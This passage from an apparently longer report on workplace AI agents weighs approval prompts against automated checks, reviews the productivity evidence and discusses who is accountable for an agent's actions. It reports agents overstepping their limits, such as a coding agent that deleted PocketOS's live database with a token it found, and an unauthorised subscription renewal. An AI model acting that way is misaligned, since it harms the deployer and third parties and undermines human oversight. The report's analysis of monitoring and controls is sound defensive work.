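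But if most blocks are false alarms, staff may learn to override them all, including the few true alarms, much as they came to disregard the prompts. The checks would also miss some dangerous actions. If a company's agents took 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, nearly two dangerous actions would get through each day, or about 600 a year. The harm they cause would depend on how much the agents can access and change.

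### What experienced users do instead of approving

Many experienced users had stopped approving single actions before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions increased too, from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically around 45 seconds.)

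Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: new users check each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. Besides approving actions, the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) oversaw the agent by setting limits before it started and revising its plans with it.

Other explanations are less flattering. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have been slow to find the setting that changes this. Experienced people may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually trusting from the start.

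Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic also lists other reasons, including that users had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

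Watching an agent work therefore seems to help people steer it better than approving each command does, but to protect them less from harm. Someone watching can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which a prompt about a single command may never reveal. But a deletion like the one at PocketOS is over before they can interrupt it. Watching is also tiring. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions and often missing what it did. Anthropic's study doesn't compare how often harm occurs at each level of user experience, so it doesn't settle whether experienced users are safer.

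### When it still pays to ask a person

Anthropic recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on. It also argues against requiring approval for every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make this argument, but the experiments mostly support it. The experiments don't provide evidence against requiring approval for a few kinds of action.

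Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches. Suppose again that a review takes a minute, worth about $1, and that one action in 10,000 would destroy a database at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is $5 per action. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions saves 68 cents, which is less than the review costs. One who catches 60%, as in Yan's experiment, saves about $3. If an automated check has already stopped 83% of the dangerous actions, even the better reviewer saves only 51 cents.

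If the company asks for approval only before changes to live databases, where one action in 1,000 is disastrous, the better reviewer saves about $5 per review after the same check has run. Each review costs $1. A reviewer who catches only 5% of what the check missed, like Anthropic's testers, saves about 43 cents. Human review is therefore worth its cost only where disastrous actions are relatively common and the reviewer reads each request carefully.

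An approval prompt might help more if it describes the effect ("this deletes the live customer database") instead of the command. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who inspect the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at. A person may also know things the software can't. For example, the user who asked for a clean-up knows whose files they meant, and a finance manager knows that nobody has agreed to renew the subscription. Asking them is worthwhile when the request was vague, preferably before the agent starts.

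If an action should never be allowed, it's better to block it automatically than to ask a person each time. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of out-of-bounds actions, a smaller share than the people with no rules. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 of the out-of-bounds actions they applied to.

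## How does each policy affect productivity?

A policy's effect on productivity depends on how much extra work agents get done, how much time oversight takes, and how much damage failures cause. An organisation that bans agents loses the extra work. One that monitors them keeps most of it but spends time on oversight. One that lets them run unsupervised saves that time but risks more or larger failures. Most of the measurements come from software development, where companies adopted agents early and keep a record of every change.

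### How much more code developers produce

Early trials disagreed on whether AI makes developers faster. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two that found large gains. In one, developers using an assistant that suggests code finished one task 55.8% faster. The other, a trial of 4,867 developers, found an average gain of 26%. But in a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI.

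The slowdown METR found in its first trial is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the newcomers. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Still, the refusals suggest that a company that bans coding agents may struggle to keep developers who are used to them, a drawback that output figures don't measure.

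Later studies use company records and usually count *pull requests*, sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. Engineers who used either agent in the first week later merged 24% more pull requests than a forecast based on colleagues who used neither (95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%). These engineers already had AI assistance in their code editors, so the figure estimates what an agent adds to that. They chose to adopt the agents, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, but the same method found no effect when the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened three months earlier. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

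*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. In records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, output per developer roughly doubled within ten months. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. They estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

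Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more. Light users gained nothing, and the gain in code repositories from before 2022 was small enough to be due to chance. The company also put no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for other firms.

### From code to finished software

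AI agents increase the amount of code companies produce much more than the amount of work they complete. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents increased pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. The number of tasks and projects that firms completed rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. The study's estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

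Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside a developer increased pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces had grown but total use of new apps had not.

| Study | Setting | Increase in pull requests | Increase in finished output |
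|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft, early 2026 | 24% | Not measured |
| He and colleagues | One software company, to April 2026 | About 46% | Not measured |
| Chen and Stratton | 718 firms, to March 2026 | 23% | Not significant, at most 12% |
| Demirer and colleagues | More than 100,000 GitHub developers, 2022 to 2026 | 65% | 20% (releases) |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output of a stage is

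*Y* = [½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³]^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, and agents double *X* while people do no more than before, *Y* rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise *Y* by only 26%. A firm that adds coding agents but no capacity to review, test and release their work should therefore expect a modest gain.

A ban on coding agents may thus reduce a firm's output of finished software by less than the pull request figures suggest. But these studies end in spring 2026 at the latest, and agents have improved since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes OpenAI's November report on agents doing the company's own research. OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share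 rose from 13% to 35%. A ban that reduced output only slightly in March may reduce it considerably more now.

OpenAI's success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These are a developer's estimates for its own agents and staff, so another employer's rates could be quite different. The variation across tasks is a reason to measure the benefit separately for each one.

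### Other office work

There is less evidence from outside software, and most of it concerns assistants that help a person rather than autonomous agents. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, who resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI. Less experienced workers gained the most. It also cites a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 organisations. Active users of an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, but there was no detectable wider change in how people divided their time between tasks.

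Measures of activity can be misleading here too. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) found that frequent users of AI performed 21.2% more actions in programs such as Word, but more actions don't necessarily produce a finished document or a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which an AI assistant improved how staff dealt with customers but didn't help them solve more of the customers' problems.

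Short trials could also miss the largest benefits if they give people a new tool but leave their jobs unchanged. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. However, interviews with Anthropic's own customers can't establish how large the benefit is.

### What oversight costs

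Companies reviewed code long before agents existed, so only the extra review that agents cause counts as the work of overseeing them. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms and also found longer reviews after agents arrived, with more comments and more requests for revision.

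The company coped mainly by handing review to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Thorough human review would therefore have caused longer delays than those measured, because the company stopped doing much of it.

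Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, thinks companies should go further. He argues that mandatory human review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write and doesn't provide real assurance, and that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply. The evidence clearly supports his point about volume. But companies that end human review could lose something, because review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and somebody may need that knowledge when the software fails.

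Checking also uses up more of the time saved when the agent fails more often. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and a failed attempt saves nothing. At a success rate of 79%, the agent saves an average of 2.4 hours before checking, and checking uses up about a fifth of that. At 25%, it saves an average of 45 minutes, and checking uses up two-thirds.

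Computing is a growing expense, though most of it goes on running the agents themselves. Spending on Claude Code at He and colleagues' company rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI ran up bills of $23,000 a day. Banning agents would save this money. Checking their actions automatically adds little to the expense. Anthropic describes the extra computing per tool call as small and in August stopped charging for it on its individual and Team plans.

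None of these studies counts the security staff who keep the inventory of agents, write the rules and answer alerts. That could be a large omission, since answering the alerts from the email rule described earlier would take more than one person working full time.

### Do automated checks let teams ship 25% more?

Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Some gain is plausible, since their agents spend less time waiting for approval. But Anthropic doesn't mention a control group or say whether it compared these people with other users or with their own earlier output.

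If a study compares one group of users with others, that group may have been more productive to begin with. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the developers who adopted AI tools early had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers. If a study compares users with their own past, something else may have changed at the same time, such as the model they used or the project they were working on.

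Such differences can account for much of an apparent effect. The simplest estimate by He and colleagues put the gain from adoption at 42%. It fell to 22% after they allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month, and to about 14% when they compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted. They think this last method understates gains that grow with use. Nobody has made either adjustment to Anthropic's 25%.

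The figure would also be hard to apply to the choice between policies. If Anthropic had randomly assigned people to auto mode or manual approval, the difference would measure how much approval prompts reduce productivity, but not how much productivity a company loses by using an automated check instead of no check. A developer who was already skipping the prompts would save no waiting time by switching to auto mode.

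### Rework, failed releases and abandoned projects

The database deletion at PocketOS shows how much damage a single failure can do, but ordinary mistakes also reduce productivity because somebody has to correct them. The evidence on these mistakes is mixed so far.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Their measures would also miss defects nobody had noticed yet.

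Other evidence gives more cause for concern. Pandita, Devanbu, Izadi and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from open-source projects and found that developers later changed or deleted more of the agent-written code than of the human-written code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI delivered changes faster but less reliably. DORA's data are observational, so pressure to deliver quickly might explain both the AI use and the failures. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, the technology chief of Harness, which sells a software delivery platform, says that the heaviest users of AI have more failed deployments and security incidents, but he gives no numbers.

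None of this research compares supervised agents with unsupervised ones. Most of the code in He and colleagues' study still went through human or automated review, so the code's stable quality doesn't show that a company could safely remove both kinds of review.

Data on abandoned projects are even harder to use. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) repeats an often-quoted figure that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The figure covers AI in general, not just agents, and doesn't separate pilots that failed because the tool made dangerous mistakes from those that failed because nobody found a use for it. It also doesn't distinguish between ending a small pilot after a month, which may be a cheap way to learn that a project won't work, and abandoning an agent after rebuilding a department around it, which would cost far more.

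### Do good controls speed up adoption?

Vendors of agent controls often argue that the controls increase productivity indirectly. They reason that a manager who can see what an agent is doing and stop it should be willing to give it more access, and that an agent with more access can do more useful work.

Surveys suggest that managers are limiting their use of agents. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large companies by the IT services firm Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise. The survey's report concludes that the limit on agents is "containment, not capability". But better controls might not persuade worried managers to grant more access. The EY survey mentioned earlier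 linked connected controls to reported savings, but this may be because well-run companies are better at both.

Independent evidence is indirect, but some of it suggests that controls can delay adoption, at least at first. Chen and Stratton note that the process for adopting an AI tool includes security and legal approval and varies greatly in length between firms. A firm that already has rules and a sandbox might approve the next agent faster, but their study doesn't test this.

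Coworkers seemed to strongly influence whether Microsoft engineers tried Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week more than tripled if over a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used it. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. Microsoft had approved the tool for all of them, so differences in controls probably don't explain much of this. The pattern may also partly reflect similar people working in the same teams and adopting new tools at similar times. The result is compatible with controls mattering earlier, when a company decides whether to approve a tool at all.

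Less intrusive controls may also keep employees from turning off monitoring. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely, though this is one customer's story on a supplier's website. Only such stories and vendor surveys directly support the claim that better controls lead managers to grant more access. A company could test this claim by giving some departments better logs and a reliable way to stop agents, then comparing how much access their managers approve over the next few months.

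### The missing comparison

No study in this section compares similar teams under prohibition, monitored operation and unsupervised operation. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* describes the practical difficulty of making such comparisons. A company with three possible ways of introducing AI must choose one and wait months for results, and it never learns how the other two would have worked with the same staff. It could randomly assign teams to different approaches, but this is expensive, and the firms willing to do it tend to be large.

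People may also not follow their assigned policy. METR's participants avoided tasks they would have had to do without AI. Staff under a ban might use personal AI accounts, and the employer would then credit the ban with work that AI had helped to produce. *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* (Paterson, 2026) reports that 64% of the time people spend on personal AI tools at work goes to the employer's business, though Paterson runs a company that sells monitoring for such use. A company would sensibly let agents run unsupervised only where mistakes do little harm, so the trial's results wouldn't apply to payments or live databases. Rare disasters would probably not occur during the trial.

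*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba that made part of this comparison. For 17 days in August 2024, 647 customer service workers were randomly split into two groups. One group supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while the other handled every chat themselves. This comes close to testing monitored operation against prohibition. A third group, in which the agent handled simple chats without a supervisor, would have completed the comparison. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers, which left no comparison group for studying longer-term effects.

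## Who is accountable for what an agent does?

Suppose the agent in OpenAI's invoice example renews the document-signing subscription, and the company notices a month later. The company has to pay for the contract or negotiate its way out. The finance director will want to know why an agent could commit the company to anything. To answer, the company has to trace the payment back to a task and the person who started it.

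The word "accountability" covers three different things. *Liability* is a duty to pay compensation or a penalty. *Answerability* is a duty to explain what happened and justify the decisions behind it. *Attribution* is the ability to trace an outcome to its cause. One can be clear while another is in dispute. At PocketOS, a single request with a single token deleted the database, so attribution was easy, but PocketOS and its hosting company still disagreed about who was at fault.

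### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page that said customers could not claim the reduction after travelling, and the airline refused a refund.

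Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The customer, Moffatt, won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

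Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so it depended on the airline having failed to take reasonable care. The ruling therefore doesn't make companies liable for every mistake their software makes, and a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. Other courts also don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

The airline's lack of evidence also weakened its case. It relied on contract terms that it never produced, and it gave no figure for what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight before taxes and charges. A deployer that keeps no log of its agent's actions could be at a similar disadvantage, although a court might be more lenient if a record never existed than if a party failed to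 hand it over.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. The ruling did not involve an agent, but a company that is liable for its software's statements to customers will probably find it hard to avoid liability for the software's actions.

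### "The AI did it" is no defence in California

Under *California AB 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

AB 316 removes one defence and leaves the rest of the law as it was. The person suing must still prove their case. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party shares the blame.

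If one of the car rental firms had sued PocketOS in California over its lost bookings, PocketOS could not have defended itself by arguing that the agent deleted the database on its own initiative. It could still have argued that Railway's tokens gave too much power, or that nobody could have expected an agent to look for a token in an unrelated file.

That last argument is close to the one the law forbids. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers can't foresee, and that courts may struggle with this. But Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards, and he advises deployers to document their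 controls. The argument should also get weaker with each published incident. After April 2026, for example, a company can hardly claim it couldn't foresee a coding agent using a credential it finds.

Accountability is harder to settle when the deployer has been careful and the agent does damage anyway. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Even a good automated check misses some dangerous actions. If a court finds that the deployer took reasonable care, the victim may have to bear the loss.

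The usual alternative is *strict liability*, under which a defendant must pay even if it was careful. That would put the cost on the organisation that profits from the agent and decides how many tasks to give it. But a careful deployer would owe as much for an accident as a careless one, which might deter firms from using useful agents. Strict liability seems easier to justify for agents that can hurt strangers than for those whose mistakes mostly harm their own deployer.

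### The EU's duties and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what the Act requires of deployers of *high-risk* systems, which include AI for recruitment and credit scoring. The table applies the main duties to an agent that screens job applications.

| Duty of the deployer | What it could mean for the screening agent |
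|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | A recruiter understands the agent's limits and can overrule it |
| Monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions | Somebody regularly checks how the agent ranks applicants |
| Suspend use and notify the supplier and the authorities if the system may present a risk | The recruiter can take the agent out of service |
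| Keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them | The company can reconstruct a rejection from five months ago |
| Tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them | Applicants learn that an AI system helped to assess them |

None of these duties applies yet. Deployers had been preparing for 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under EU product-safety law, such as software in medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

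The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already in use on the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Suppliers often give agents new models and tools, so some of these systems may lose their exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change.

Most coding and invoice agents probably fall outside the high-risk category. For them, the list is still a useful summary of what a regulator considers adequate supervision. The condition about control of the logs is especially important for a company whose agent runs on a supplier's computers, because the supplier may hold the only copy.

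### The first disputes about agents

The most prominent appeal ruling on agents so far came from a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant's traffic a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

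On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed.

This ruling helps developers more than the people and companies that use their agents. If the user is the one who gains access, an employer that sends an agent to a website that forbids agents may face the dispute instead of the developer. But the court was interpreting "access" in anti-hacking law, and did not decide who would pay if the assistant bought the wrong thing. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges also noted limits to their holding. Comet's assistant relies on a user's direction, and a court might treat an agent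 that can start work by itself, such as OpenClaw, differently.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models. Neither the chairman's view nor the senators' proposal settles who pays when an agent harms a consumer, a question that PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm* described as wide open in June 2026.

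### How the three policies compare

Monitoring, restricting or freeing an agent does not remove a company's liability, but the choice greatly affects what evidence the company has. The entries below are inferences from the law and incidents described so far.

| Policy | Who pays | Who has to explain | Can anyone trace the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Possibly the company, if an employee used a hidden agent for work | The employee, and whoever was supposed to enforce the ban | Often not, because the agent may use the employee's login |
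| Monitored operation | The deployer, but it can show what care it took | Those who set the agent's limits and those who watched it | Usually, inside the company's own systems |
| Unsupervised operation | The deployer, with little evidence for its defence | Whoever let the agent run | Only from records that other systems happen to keep |

A company that bans agents may still be liable when an employee uses one. Employers are generally liable for what staff do in the course of their work, and an employee who uses a forbidden agent to answer customers is still doing the company's work. The ban may help to show that the company took care, especially if it also blocked unapproved applications. It won't help anyone find out what happened, because the employee has good reason not to mention the agent.

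Monitoring produces the most evidence, some of which may help the other side in a lawsuit. A log that shows an alarm at 10:04 and no response until the next day is good evidence of negligence. Most companies would still be worse off without the log, even if some might prefer not to know, because they could neither correct the fault nor show that a supplier caused it, and a court may hold the missing log against them.

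A company that leaves an agent unsupervised often has to rely on other people's records. For example, Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, could see the request that deleted it. But a hosting company's records won't show what task the agent was doing or what it had read beforehand.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Tracing an action gets harder when several agents share a task. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance describes a payment approval system in which one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the payment. When something goes wrong, investigators struggle to determine which component or design choice caused it.

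Suppose the planning agent decides to pay an overdue invoice. The retrieval agent finds the supplier's bank details in an old email, and the execution agent sends $20,000 to an account that the supplier no longer uses. The bank's record points to the execution agent, which did what the others asked. The loss also happened because the retrieval agent chose a poor source, the planning agent didn't ask for verified details, and whoever designed the system allowed a payment without a check against the supplier register.

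Three separate logs may not show how the events they record are connected. Rerunning the task may not help either because, according to the guidance, agents may act differently even when the prompts look identical.

The guidance recommends a single log for all exchanges between agents. It also advises companies to stop agents from delegating work without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and leaves a record of who granted what to whom. With such a record, an investigator could trace the $20,000 back from the execution agent to the person in accounts who started the task.

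The company still owes the supplier $20,000, whichever agent made the mistake. Identifying that agent matters to the company for fixing the fault, and for recovering the loss if one of the agents came from an outside vendor.

The difficulty grows when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover.

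If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on the wrong quantity, each company can inspect only its own agent's log. Regular trading partners could agree in advance to share logs after a dispute, but a company whose agent deals with strangers online has no such agreement.

### Records that reveal tampering

A log is weak evidence if the company that wrote it could have changed it afterwards. In June 2026, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposed AgentBound, a system meant to let outsiders verify the record for themselves. (Kaul and Lan work at eBay.)

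AgentBound checks each action against three sets of rules before it runs. The first is the authority that the owner has delegated to the agent. The second, which the paper calls a *behavioral constitution*, contains the owner's signed rules, such as when to ask a person. The third describes what the action does on the particular website or service and whether anyone can reverse it. Each check can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and AgentBound applies the strictest result.

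The system then writes a *governance receipt*. In the paper's example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its delegated authority permits this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review. The receipt records both results, the final decision and the requirement for human approval.

Two techniques make changes to the receipt detectable. A *hash* is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. The receipt includes the hash of the owner's rules, so the company can't later claim that a stricter version was in force. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The agent signs the receipt first, then the AgentBound service signs the whole package, including the agent's signature. If someone later edits the receipt, the signatures no longer match.

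An auditor can check the signatures, fetch the rules the receipt refers to, and rerun the decision. Rerunning it depends on fixed rules, so this would be less reliable if the check used an AI model.

The proposal has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. An action that bypasses the checkpoint leaves no receipt. Someone who steals the signing keys could forge receipts. A company that runs the service and holds the keys could do the same, so outsiders still have to trust whoever holds the keys. A signature protects only the receipt it belongs to, so the system also depends on a separate store from which nobody can delete receipts.

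A genuine receipt can also record a bad decision. If the owner's rules didn't cover contracts, the subscription renewal could get a valid receipt showing that it passed every check. If the action needed a person's approval, the receipt could prove that someone gave it, but not that they had read the request. It also wouldn't explain why the agent tried to renew the subscription.

Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results, so for now it is only a well-specified idea. It would be most useful to a company that expects to have to convince someone who doesn't trust it, such as a regulator or the other side in a lawsuit. A company that only wants to find its own mistakes can probably manage with an ordinary log that its agents can't alter.

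### The person who takes the blame

Better records create a problem, because they often lead to the employee who clicked "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over the outcome.

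Approval prompts fit this description well. If a command destroys a database, the log will show who allowed it, but it may not show that this was the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon or that the prompt never mentioned a live database. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so an employee who approves one has done what most people would do. Punishing that employee does not change the prompts that the next one will see.

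Company statements after incidents can also shift blame to the people using the agents. Amazon attributed its AWS outage to "user error", although the engineer using the agent may not have been the person who misconfigured the permissions. Meta's spokesperson pointed to the engineer who had followed the agent's advice.

Brinsa argues that responsibility should rest with the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. On this view, a manager who gives an agent administrative rights is accountable for what it does with them, and a reviewer is accountable only for what they could see and stop. This usefully puts pressure on the people who can narrow an agent's access, which reviewers usually can't do. Narrower access would have been the strongest protection at both PocketOS and AWS.

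The principle is harder to apply when several parties set the access. PocketOS created the token that the agent used to delete the company's database, and left the token where the agent could find it. Railway decided what the token could do. Cursor supplied the agent. Each had some power to prevent the deletion, but none of them chose it. The principle also shouldn't excuse a reviewer who had a clear warning and plenty of time but still approved the action.

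The EU's requirement that overseers have authority and support offers reviewers some protection if companies take it seriously. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the original deadline, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. A company needs a named reviewer and a record of what that person may decide, what should make them intervene and whom they can turn to. If an agent causes harm, this record would show whether the reviewer could have prevented it, so that they aren't made a scapegoat just because they were named.

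The crumple zone matters more for answerability than for liability. An employer usually has to compensate the victim of an employee's mistake, so the reviewer is more likely to lose their job than to pay damages. The Australian guidance advises organisations to set out legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies. If they do this before an incident, whoever accepts the risk of giving an agent broad access has to say so before anyone is looking for someone to blame.

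### Contracts between developers and deployers

A company that deploys an agent usually gets it, or at least the model, from a supplier. According to OpenAI's guide, their responsibilities depend on who runs the agent. If the company runs the agent on its own infrastructure, it manages the credentials, the access controls and the machines, while the supplier runs the model and processes the data sent to it. If the supplier runs the whole agent, it takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers' data apart. In both cases the company decides who may use the agent, what it can access and when it needs approval.

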